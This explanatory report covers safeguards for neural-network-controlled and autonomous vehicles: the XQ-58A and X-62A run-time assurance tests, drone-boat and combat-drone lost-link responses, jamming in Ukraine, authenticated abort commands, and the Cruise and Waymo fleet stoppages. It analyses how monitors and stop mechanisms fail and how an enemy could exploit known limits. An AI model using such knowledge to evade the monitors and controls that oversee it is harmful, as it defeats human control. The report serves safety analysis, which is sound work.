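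In July 2023, the Air Force used neural networks to fly the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) lists the safeguards, which included some that worked independently of the neural-network agent. Onboard software disabled the agent if it exceeded speed or altitude limits, and a remote pilot could also disable it. The agent was also supposed to disable itself, which is useful as an extra safeguard, but a badly malfunctioning agent may not detect that it has crossed a limit.

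After an automatic stop, the drone's own software brought roll and pitch to zero, held the current speed and gave control to the remote pilot. That is a sensible safe state over a test range. The analysis nonetheless judged the whole arrangement "effective but imperfect," for several reasons:

- The software that clipped the agent's commands checked each one against a minimum and maximum. It could not catch dangerous combinations, or a series of acceptable commands that made the drone swing more and more widely.
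- Testers could not easily change the altitude and speed limits, so they had no way to test the automatic stop without flying the drone up to the real ones.
- The remote pilot's display showed whether autonomy mode was on, but that did not always mean the agent was in control.

The display problem resembles the one at the Patriot command center in 2003, where the officer in charge was not thinking about which mode the batteries were in. A remote pilot who can't tell whether the agent is flying may disable it late or assume that it is already off.

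A monitor that is independent of the AI agent can still share weaknesses with it, because the monitor also needs sensors. Hobbs and colleagues note that if an F-16's inertial navigation system failed, Auto GCAS could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its inputs and stops intervening when it detects a failure. This is safe only while the jet is otherwise being flown properly, which on an uncrewed jet would depend on the agent.

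### A pilot tries to break the limits

In September 2024, engineers and the Test Pilot School tested a newer kind of safeguard on the X-62A. They set an artificial floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet, so a failure would leave the jet high above the ground, avoiding the problem with the XQ-58A. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes five flights and 14 test points in which a pilot deliberately tried to break these and other limits.

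Their software, Guardrails, mixes the two sets of commands gradually instead of switching between them:

command sent = (1 − λ) × d + λ × b, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the smallest margin the jet would have during the backup maneuver if it began the maneuver now, and β sets how sharply the backup's share of control rises as that margin shrinks. If β were 0.01 per foot, a value made up for illustration, the backup would have under 1% of the control at a margin of 500 feet, 37% at 100 feet and all of it at zero. The backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn, which also keeps the jet out of forbidden airspace.

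Guardrails kept the jet inside its altitude and airspace limits on every test point. The g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the real jet responded in more complicated ways than the software's simplified model. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the jet bounced gently up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup. Guardrails also took over relatively far from the floor. The engineers could have damped the bouncing by giving the backup more control, but they wanted to leave the pilot as much control as possible.

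The flights are stronger evidence than a simulation, and a hostile human is a good stand-in for an agent that has gone wrong. But no learned agent flew in these tests, and one could find combinations of commands that a trained pilot wouldn't think of. Singletary also runs a company that turns this research into products.

### From test jet to combat drones, 2025 and 2026

The early X-62A flights left out much of what makes combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real-world sensors, contested airspace, uncooperative opponents and any mission other than air-to-air combat among the omissions. It also describes VENOM, an Air Force program that planned to use operationally configured F-16s as test beds for autonomy.

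Some of those gaps have since narrowed. During 2025, students at the Test Pilot School flew agents that evaded simulated missiles. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports more than 100 test points and says engineers could develop and test updates within hours. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), an agent used data from an onboard sensor to complete 27 intercepts of a live target over eight flights in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* identifies the sensor as infrared and says a radar will follow.

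The Air Force is also building Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet drones with no safety pilot to take over. They are meant to fly beside crewed fighters and take direction from the fighters' pilots. Stassis (2026) writes in *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* that officials want 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032.

Progress was quick in the fall of 2026. In October, the Air Force announced that an F-22 had directed a YFQ-44A drone in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that drones had flown in formation and carried out long-range combat tactics using software from the company Shield AI. On December 1, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis,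 2026) reported that a YFQ-42A had fired a real missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert.

These drones have two layers of software. Mission autonomy, the "AI pilot," chooses maneuvers based on a person's broad instructions. Flight autonomy, which includes the autopilot, keeps the aircraft in the air. In one test of the YFQ-42A, operators turned on autonomy mode from a ground console and then sent commands for more than four hours, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight*. Because the layers are separate, an operator can in principle turn off the AI pilot and leave the drone flying.

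That makes the lower layer critical, and it failed on April 6, 2026, when a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from its manufacturer's airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. A safety review blamed an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. General Atomics' president told Aviation Week, in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that the fault was in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot.

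General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) announced on May 21 that flights had resumed with updated software after a pause of about six weeks. The pause applied only to that model, and the Air Force kept flying the YFQ-44A. A company spokesman said that safeguards had "worked as intended," according to EurAsian Times (2026). Although they didn't save the aircraft, they may have protected people on the ground.

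No public account blames the AI pilot, and disengaging it would not have corrected the autopilot's figures for weight and balance. The accident is closer to the case of the heavy jet in the table above, where software that everyone relies on uses incorrect information about the aircraft. It happened just after takeoff, when an aircraft has little altitude in which to recover. There is no public information on whether anyone could have noticed the error before takeoff, what limits would trigger an automatic stop of the AI pilot on these drones, or what the aircraft would do next if its radio were jammed.

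### What an enemy could do with the limits

Jamming can't block an onboard backup, but an enemy who has learned its limits may be able to exploit them. If a drone never goes below a certain altitude, an enemy can escape by diving below that altitude. An enemy who triggers the backup can also easily predict the drone's next move, because it then flies a simple maneuver. A level turn or a wings-level pull-up is safe when the drone is in danger of hitting the ground, but much less safe when a missile is close behind it.

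Designers can respond by setting lower floors for combat than for testing, much as Auto GCAS has a mode with smaller buffers for pilots who need to fly low. Every such change removes some protection. Automatic fallback also works only if the backup has somewhere safe to take the vehicle, which not every drone or boat does.

### No limit describes a mistaken target

Run-time assurance can enforce only limits that engineers can define on things the aircraft measures, such as altitude, g-force or the distance to an airspace boundary. No instrument measures whether a target is really an enemy aircraft. Usually the best available source is the same recognition model that the monitor is supposed to check, and a monitor that relies on the model's label can't catch its mistakes. A reply to an identification signal is independent evidence, but the absence of a reply proves little, as the Tornado's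 faulty transmitter showed. Statistical monitors can show that a model's error rate has risen, but not whether the model has misidentified a particular target.

Engineers can still program the drone to fire only inside a permitted area, within a set period, and with an operator's consent. These limits reduce the number of people and aircraft that a mistake could harm. But a friendly jet returning to a carrier, like Nathan White's F/A-18, could be in the permitted area during that period. Only the operator could then prevent the mistake, and the operator may be looking at the same wrong label as the drone.

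## Drone boats and attack drones that lose their software or radio link

When the X-62A's safety trips disengage a learned agent, a pilot in the cockpit takes over. An uncrewed boat or drone has nobody aboard, so its designers must decide beforehand what it will do if its software develops a fault or it loses its radio or satellite connection to the operator (a "lost link"). An enemy can cause a lost link with a jammer, a transmitter that drowns out the operator's signal.

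### Choosing a response in advance

| Response | What it costs the owner | How an enemy can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Idle or land on the spot | The vehicle becomes an obstacle, and somebody has to fetch it | Jam it, then capture it |
| Loiter (circle or hover) | Fuel or battery, and the decision is only postponed | Keep jamming until it runs out |
| Return to base | The mission | Feed it false navigation signals, or follow it to its crew |
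| Self-destruct | The vehicle, and possibly bystanders | Destroy it with a jammer alone |
| Carry on | The power to recall it | Lure it with a decoy |

Designers can chain these responses. A surveillance drone might circle for five minutes in case the link comes back, then fly home, then ditch in a field if its battery runs low.

They also have to define when a link counts as lost. A common method is a heartbeat, a short message that the control station sends at regular intervals. Suppose the station sends one every second and the radio drops 10% of them at random. If the boat treats the link as lost after three missed messages in a row, it will be wrong about three times an hour. If it waits for ten, false alarms will almost never happen, but at 35 knots it will travel 180 meters before reacting, compared with 54 meters for three. Real radio losses come in bursts, such as when a wave or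 headland blocks the signal, so false alarms would be more frequent.

### The Navy's boats go dead in the water, May 2025

A vehicle can also stop obeying its operator while its radio still works. In May 2025, the US Navy was trying to launch and recover more than 30 drone boats from a combat ship off California. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (Holliday et al., 2025) reports that more than a dozen rejected their inputs and automatically idled as a fail-safe. Personnel towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m.

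The fail-safe stopped the boats at once, and the fault was obvious to everyone. But it left a dozen boats drifting among other vessels in the dark, which is more dangerous than one boat idling in open water, and they remained a hazard for the rest of the exercise. The boats all relied on Lattice, autonomy software made by the defense company Anduril. A shared fault would explain why so many stopped together, though no public account gives the exact cause. An enemy who learned what kind of input the boats reject could try to strand a squadron the same way.

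The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But in the routine follow-up report, which Holliday and colleagues saw, four sailors accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military. The sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and vetted.

### A towed boat capsizes its towboat, June 2025

On June 23, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the drone accelerated past it and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. The Navy told DefenseScoop that the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). It did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a malfunction.

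Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) reports the later finding. The drone boat was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, built by BlackSea Technologies and running autonomy software from the contractor L3Harris. Crews were supposed to keep the autonomy mode off until the boats were well out to sea, and a safety lock enforced this. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent the boat a message that disabled the lock.

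Once switched on, the autonomy mode required the drone boat to stay 80 meters from every other object, but the boat was tied to a towboat. It sped off, pulled against the tow line, and swung back and forth across the towboat's bow until the towboat capsized. The drone boat then turned toward the man in the water. Another towboat's captain put his vessel between them while a third crew pulled the man out. The 80-meter rule normally prevents collisions, but it probably helped cause this accident because the boat kept maneuvering to reach a distance that the short tow line made impossible.

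The episode took three minutes. In terms of the time condition, the captain detected the fault and decided to act within seconds, but he could never deliver the command because he had no way of taking control of the boat. The people best placed to see a fault may be bystanders like this captain, who can't use a stop that works only from a console on the dock.

Afterwards, the teams added a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its mode prominently. The button also makes sabotage harder, since an intruder on the radio channel could otherwise send the same command deliberately. The display addresses the confusion about modes that contributed to the Patriot shootdown in April 2003 and analysts found again in the XQ-58A drone.

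### A collision with an idle boat, July 2025

During another test in July, one drone boat stalled. While officials worked on the software, a second boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. The boats came from two rival companies, BlackSea and Saronic. Jeans (2025) broke the story for Reuters and obtained videos of the collision. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the stalled boat as adrift and the other as approaching at high speed.

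The stalled boat hurt nobody by stopping, but another boat hit it. An idle vessel is safe only if everything nearby can detect and avoid it. Nobody has publicly explained why the moving boat failed to do so. If its software relied on other boats reporting their positions, it might not have detected one whose software had crashed, but this is a guess.

### What the companies disputed

The video and the Navy's statement leave no reasonable doubt that the collision and the capsizing happened, but their causes are less certain. A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both came from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added from outside. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. Two other people said that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had indefinitely paused an L3Harris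 contract worth close to $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety. It later told Manson that the operator who sent the mistaken message was not its employee, disputing who was to blame more than what happened.

Anduril did not deny that its systems had failed. It said the failures were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests and that competitors had supplied the stories, which left out the context, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that established contractors were trying to knock the company down. He may be right about their motive, and tests are meant to find faults. But a low failure rate per test does little to reassure when one fault can idle a dozen boats at once, and the sailors were complaining about how the company handled the fault.

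Drone boats have since moved beyond trials. *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that a Saronic boat sent to the region in March had picked up the crew. A boat that responds to a fault by idling during such a rescue leaves people in the water, so the best response to a fault can change within a single trip.

### Jamming over Ukraine

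Jamming is routine in Ukraine, unlike in the Navy's case, and drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS. Most are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target by watching video from the drone's camera. If the enemy cuts the link, CSIS writes, most uncrewed systems fall out of the sky or drift off course.

Drone losses to jamming are hard to count because a pilot whose screen goes blank may not know whether the cause was a jammer, a hill or a loose wire. In EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*, a Russian anti-drone commander says that only 10 in 100 Ukrainian drones reach their target. The headline attributes all the losses to electronic warfare (EW), but the commander also blames terrain, since a drone launched from low ground loses contact behind higher ground. He also had an obvious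 interest in claiming high losses. His claim shows that jamming can be severe on some parts of the front, but it can't be used to estimate a loss rate for the whole war.

Holliday and colleagues reported that systems made by the American company Anduril also proved vulnerable to jamming in Ukraine. Soldiers of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, found that Anduril's Altius attack drones crashed or missed their targets, and stopped using them in 2024. Anduril told Reuters that the failures Reuters had documented were "isolated examples" and that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours.

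### Terminal guidance takes over the last stretch

One answer to jamming is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) describes drones that pilots still fly by hand, but with neural networks that recognize objects and steer the last stretch to the target, which is called terminal guidance. The pilot locks onto a vehicle on the screen. The software then finds the same vehicle in each new video frame and steers to keep it in the center, without needing a radio link.

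By the summer of 2025, one Ukrainian module could reportedly lock on to a target from 2,000 meters away. At an assumed speed of 25 meters per second, that leaves 80 seconds before impact, compared with 20 seconds for a lock at 500 meters.

During terminal guidance, the operator can call off the strike only if the link works, and the link is most likely to fail then because the drone is close to the enemy's jammers and far from its pilot. Before drones had terminal guidance, a jammed drone usually missed, so jamming happened to stop bad strikes as well as good ones. A guided drone goes on to hit whatever its software is tracking. If a bus drives between the drone and the truck it was following, the tracker may switch to the bus, much like the munition in the invented example of the time condition. The pilot may see this happen but be unable to stop it, or may not see it at all.

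Software does not yet choose targets for most drones. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reports that AI helps drones navigate and recognize targets under jamming but can't fully replace the operator. CSIS says nobody has fielded a fully autonomous individual drone, and that Russia's V2U has come closest. If a V2U-type drone that finds its own target lost its link, it would lose its operator before anyone had approved the target.

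Long-range drones are also getting harder to divert. A Ukrainian adviser quoted in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) says Russia has equipped Geran attack drones to navigate by comparing the ground with stored map images. They therefore depend less on the satellite signals that Ukraine can jam.

### Fiber-optic cable keeps the operator in charge

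The other way to counter jamming is to replace the radio link with a cable. A fiber-optic drone unspools a hair-thin glass fiber, many kilometers long, that carries video to the operator and commands to the drone. It emits no radio signal and can't be jammed. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*, Ukraine's jamming worked so well that it pushed Russia first to fiber and then to jam-resistant radio.

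The effect on the battlefield was large. The Atlantic Council credits Russian fiber-optic drones with helping to make Ukraine's position in Kursk untenable before its withdrawal in March 2025. Ukraine then raced to catch up:

- Its forces received 374,000 fiber-optic drones in 2025 through the state procurement agency, and by April 2026 had already received more than 92% of that number again, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026).
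- StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put the share of drones guided by fiber in April at 32% for Ukraine and 24% for Russia. It gives no source, and in January Ukraine's commander-in-chief had said his side was still only "catching up," as reported in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026).
- In Ukraine's National Guard the share has risen from about a fifth to 70%, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*.

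A fiber-optic cable is the only one of these fixes that improves the pilot's ability to call off a strike, though armies adopted it to hit more targets. The pilot sees a clear picture until impact and can turn the drone away in the last second.

Fiber-optic cables do snag and snap, though, and the drone then needs a fallback just as it would after losing a radio link. Its designers may have prepared less for this if they assumed the cable would hold. The worst case may be the "sleeper" drone. The Institute for the Study of War relays Ukrainian reports of Russian fiber-optic drones that lie beside supply roads until a target approaches and the crew activates them. If a passing truck cuts the fiber, the crew can neither detonate nor disarm the explosive charge left at the roadside.

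### What stopping and carrying on each cost

If a radio-controlled attack drone stops when it loses its link, anyone with a jammer can stop it, but if it carries on, its owner can't recall it. Suppose, for illustration, that an army sends out 100 drones and jamming cuts the link to 60. With a working link, the pilots would call off 5 strikes in every 100 because a civilian appears or the target turns out to be wrong, and every drone that isn't stopped hits. Then 38 drones hit if the jammed ones stop, and 98 hit if they carry on, including 3 that the pilots would have called off.

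| Lost-link rule | Intended strikes | Strikes the pilot would have called off |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 38 | 0 |
| Carry on | 95 | 3 |

Carrying on adds 57 intended strikes and 3 unwanted ones, a ratio of 19 to 1. If jamming cuts the link to only 20 drones, it adds 19 intended strikes and 1 unwanted one, so the ratio is the same. The ratio depends on how often pilots would call off a strike, not on how much the enemy jams. It is 99 to 1 over a trench line where they would call off one strike in 100, and 4 to 1 in a town where they would call off one in five.

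Heavy jamming therefore makes it useful for a drone to continue its attack after losing its radio link, but it is a poor reason to allow this everywhere. A commander could set the rule by location, so that a drone that loses its link dives on a locked target at the front but breaks off over a village. The calculation also assumes that jamming is unrelated to the need to call off a strike, but an enemy could switch on a jammer when civilians are close, knowing that the attacker will be blamed for the resulting deaths.

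### Limits of time and area

Limits fixed before launch let a drone carry on without its operator but restrict where and for how long. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires weapons to end an engagement that they can't complete within such limits. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines similarly bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control.

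Cutting the time a drone can fly after losing its link by a factor of 10 cuts the area it can reach by a factor of 100. At 30 meters per second, a drone that flies for ten minutes after losing its link can end up anywhere within 18 kilometers, an area of about 1,000 square kilometers. If it must stop after one minute, it can reach only 1.8 kilometers, or about 10 square kilometers. A commander can realistically check the smaller area for schools and friendly troops before a launch, but nobody can check 1,000 square kilometers and be sure that they stay clear.

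No jammer can reach the drone's internal clock either. A position taken from satellite signals is easier to falsify. To detect this, a drone could use image matching, as the Geran does, to work out its position by comparing the ground below with a stored map, and break off if the satellite position disagrees. This check would fail over open water or fresh snow, where there is little to match.

Limits on area and time don't stop a drone from mistaking a bus for a truck inside the permitted area. An enemy who learns the time limit can also exploit it, for example by hiding a column under trees for 30 minutes and then driving on. Ending the flight when the time runs out is also difficult. Ditching leaves explosives in a field unless the fuze disarms itself, the remaining battery may be too low for a return, and detonating in the air scatters fragments. Even so, limits are the most dependable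 of the proposed safeguards, because they need no radio link or recognition model. Their main weakness is that tight limits make a weapon less useful, which tempts commanders to loosen them.

### Authenticated abort commands

An abort command is useful only if the drone can trust it. Otherwise an enemy could record or invent one and bring down every drone in range. Authentication works roughly like this:

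1. Before launch, the control station and the drone store a secret key that no other drone has.
2. To abort, the station writes a short message with the drone's identity number and a counter that goes up with every message.
3. It combines the message with the key to compute a code, and sends both.
4. The drone repeats the computation with its own copy of the key. It obeys only if the codes match and the counter is higher than the last one.

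A random guess at a 128-bit code has about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of being right, and the counter prevents an enemy from replaying an earlier abort command. Each drone has its own key, so an enemy who captures one and extracts its key can stop only that drone. If the whole fleet shared a key, the enemy could stop every drone, a smaller version of what happens when an attacker seizes a fleet's management channel.

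Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, recommends authentication and separate keys for autonomous forces, drawing on how states protect nuclear weapons. Authentication is part of what he calls integrity of command, and separate keys are part of containment, which keeps one breach from compromising the whole force. He expects militaries to adopt both measures willingly because they protect the commander's control. Militaries are more likely to resist a third safeguard, checks on the orders themselves, because it limits the commander. An abort that a second officer could send would be one such check.

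None of this gets a message through a jammer, but a short message is harder to jam than a stream of steering commands. Suppose steering takes 20,000 bits per second, and the station sends a 200-bit abort message over a full second at the same power. Each bit of the abort then carries 100 times the energy of a steering bit. In open air, a jammer needs about 100 times the power to block the abort, or has to be ten times closer. If steering fails two kilometers from the jammer, the abort should still get through until the drone is about 200 meters away. At 25 meters per second, that gives the operator 72 more seconds to send it.

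The operator still needs a reason to send it. If jamming has also blocked the video, only someone with another view, such as the crew of a reconnaissance drone overhead, will see the bus.

A drone that receives no abort command can't detect whether the operator chose not to send one or the command was blocked. Designers can instead make the drone wait for an authenticated go-ahead, but then jamming stops it. Authentication only proves who sent a message, so someone still has to decide what the drone does when none arrives.

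A mixed rule seems the most defensible for now. If a drone loses its link before an operator has confirmed a target, it breaks off the attack. After confirmation, it may finish the attack, but only on that target and within a short time limit, while still listening for an abort signal. With a lock at 500 meters, the drone is out of the operator's control for at most 20 seconds. Artillery crews already accept this kind of risk, since a shell can be in the air for longer and nobody can call it back. The rule has two drawbacks: the army loses every drone that the enemy jams before lock-on, and a lock from 2,000 meters would extend the time without control to 80 seconds, which is long enough for a street to fill with people.

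### What the Autonomous Warfare Command has said

The Autonomous Warfare Command, the organization best placed to set such rules for American forces, is still being built. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the four-star command on September 30, 2026, to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the services. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also create a component command. Funding has grown faster than the command structure. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which succeeded the program behind the Navy's 2025 boat tests, started with $225 million, and the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal 2027, according to CSIS.

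The command appears to have said nothing publicly about lost links, abort commands or limits set before launch. Its approved mission, as Vincent quotes it from a memo of November 30, is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange." The milestones she reports concern staffing, legal authorities and the choice of a commander, whom the Pentagon plans to propose to the president by January 7, 2027. Silence at this stage proves little, because the Pentagon had released few details of any kind by October, according to *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by The Intercept. The Pentagon may also treat lost-link behavior as secret, since an enemy who knows the rule can exploit it.

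There are two early chances to fill the gap. In the memo, the two officials in charge of setting up the command gave their team until December 4 to send guidance to the joint force and until December 31 to consult Congress about the command's powers. The command is supposed to begin operating by October 1, 2027. If it buys drones in bulk before anyone decides what they should do when they lose their radio link, each manufacturer will choose for its own product, and operators will have to remember which drones return and which keep going.

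## Stopping whole robotaxi fleets: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2025

No armed force has published an account of simultaneously stopping hundreds of vehicles that rely on models learned from data, but robotaxi companies have had to do so in public. Their fleets are civilian and unarmed. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had 4,488 driverless cars in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Robotaxi companies have to report crashes and defects to regulators. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle safety in the United States. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars and the Public Utilities Commission regulates paid rides.

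The public record still has gaps. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a hearing in January 2026, Waymo cited trade secrets and declined to tell the commission how many of its cars had stalled in a power outage. Waymo released three key figures after a judge reprimanded it.

### A Cruise car pulls over with a pedestrian underneath

On October 2, 2023, at 9:29 p.m., a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise (2024) later gave the commission a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent calls its work independent, though Cruise hired the firm, supplied the data and blacked out parts of the published version.

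The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it hit the woman at 18.6 miles per hour. Its front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

The second movement was a safety maneuver. After some collisions, Cruise's software steered the car out of traffic to reach a safe state, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition. After a frontal impact with a person, the car should have made an emergency stop instead. But the woman was lying so low and close that the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. The software calculated that she was beside the car, classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to end up, but a map error made the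 software reject the spot.

The pull-over could have continued for up to 100 feet, but it ended sooner because the woman's body held back the car's wheels. A check on wheel rotation registered a malfunction 5.8 seconds after the impact and triggered a stop, which took another three seconds. Cruise had built this check to find faults in the car, but it worked here because it didn't depend on the software's mistaken estimate of where the woman was.

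According to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. The dragging had begun at 1.83 seconds, so no remote operator could have prevented it. Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles, argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote staff before moving. He suspects that Cruise chose otherwise because earlier robotaxis had drawn bad publicity by stalling and blocking streets.

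### Three weeks to halt the fleet

Every Cruise car ran similar software, so any might have done the same. Cruise's managers had this information within a day. At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, an engineer told colleagues in the company's emergency chat that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. Early that afternoon, safety and engineering staff asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a fix.

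| Time | Step | Who or what ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2, 1.78 s after impact | The car stops | Driving software |
| 1.83 s after impact | The car starts to pull over | Collision software, after classifying a side impact |
| 5.8 s after impact | The car starts its final stop | Check on wheel rotation |
| October 3, after 12:40 p.m. | The fleet stays in service | Chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West |
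| October 24 | California suspends Cruise's driverless permits | The DMV |
| By October 27 | Cruise halts driverless service everywhere | Cruise |
| November 2 | Cruise recalls 950 vehicles | Cruise, in a filing to NHTSA |

Vogt and West decided that the data didn't justify a shutdown. Vogt called the crash an "edge case," and it was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles. That is a fair argument against grounding a fleet permanently, but a weaker one against pausing it for a few days, since the company already knew what the car had done wrong. Cruise could also have looked for a narrower step, such as disabling the pull-over after any collision while the cars kept carrying passengers.

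The DMV suspended Cruise's permits partly because, it said, the company had not disclosed the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had tried to show regulators the full video over poor internet connections but hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud. If Cruise had described the dragging plainly on October 3, the DMV might have suspended its permits sooner, or Cruise might have kept them by pausing voluntarily.

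Cruise could continue degraded operations under the suspension, testing its cars with human safety drivers. The recall was a formal report of a safety defect and its remedy, and it didn't require owners to bring in their cars, as a recall for a faulty airbag would. The remedy was new software that would have kept the car still after the crash. Cruise promised to install it before any car drove without a human again.

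### Waymo's cars stop at dark traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes first request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new. The checks had worked in smaller outages.

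This time, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and their requests came faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars stood at intersections and worsened the traffic jams. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which may have slowed the replies further. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, its representatives told a city hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco.

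*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, gives the fullest account of the consequences. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the outage area and had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. In 96% of these, the car eventually continued by itself, so at most 64 required someone to retrieve the car.

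One stalled car blocked fire crews arriving at the burning substation, and another contributed to a 40-minute ambulance delay. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times to report blocked roads, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told the hearing that the same surge in requests had slowed the hotline.

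Some of these figures are uncertain. SFMTA concedes that it can't easily separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the outage, and that busy city staff left many incidents unrecorded. Waymo told the commission that without an expert review of each stoppage, nobody can be sure that the car needed help.

### Why the requests piled up

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a help desk that copes easily on most days can fail. Suppose 20 assistants cover 800 cars and each request takes a minute to answer. If each car normally asks for help once every two hours of driving, the fleet makes about seven requests a minute, and the staff can handle 20.

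Then the traffic lights go out, and each car asks for help after every ten minutes of driving. The staff can still answer only 20 requests a minute, so they need 40 minutes to get through all 800 cars. In each 40-minute cycle, a car drives for ten minutes, waits for 29 and gets help for one, so about 600 cars are standing still at any moment.

| Cars | Assistants | Driving time between requests | Average wait | Cars standing still |
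|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 20 | 2 hours | Almost none | 7 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 minutes | Almost none | 9 |
| 800 | 20 | 10 minutes | 29 minutes | 600 |
| 800 | 40 | 10 minutes | 9 minutes | 400 |
| 800 | 20 | 1 hour | Almost none | 13 |

The second row misleads planners because a trial with 100 cars would have gone smoothly in the same blackout with the same staff. With the full fleet, doubling the staff still leaves half of the cars stopped. If the cars request help less often, the queue clears without any new staff, but the software has to cross more dark intersections without human help. Outsiders can't work out the real waiting times because Waymo has kept the length of the stoppages confidential.

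Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It sent the whole fleet an update that gives cars information about regional power outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively." It also promised better emergency procedures and, at the hearing, more staff. The update addresses power outages, but it wouldn't obviously help if something else, such as smoke or an earthquake, caused hundreds of cars to send requests at the same time.

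### Who stopped the service, and what the stop achieved

Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., more than three and a half hours after dispatchers sent fire crews to the substation. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. The company presents this as its own decision, made when officials were urging residents to stay off the streets. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie had called a Waymo chief executive and asked for the cars' immediate removal, which may have prompted the suspension.

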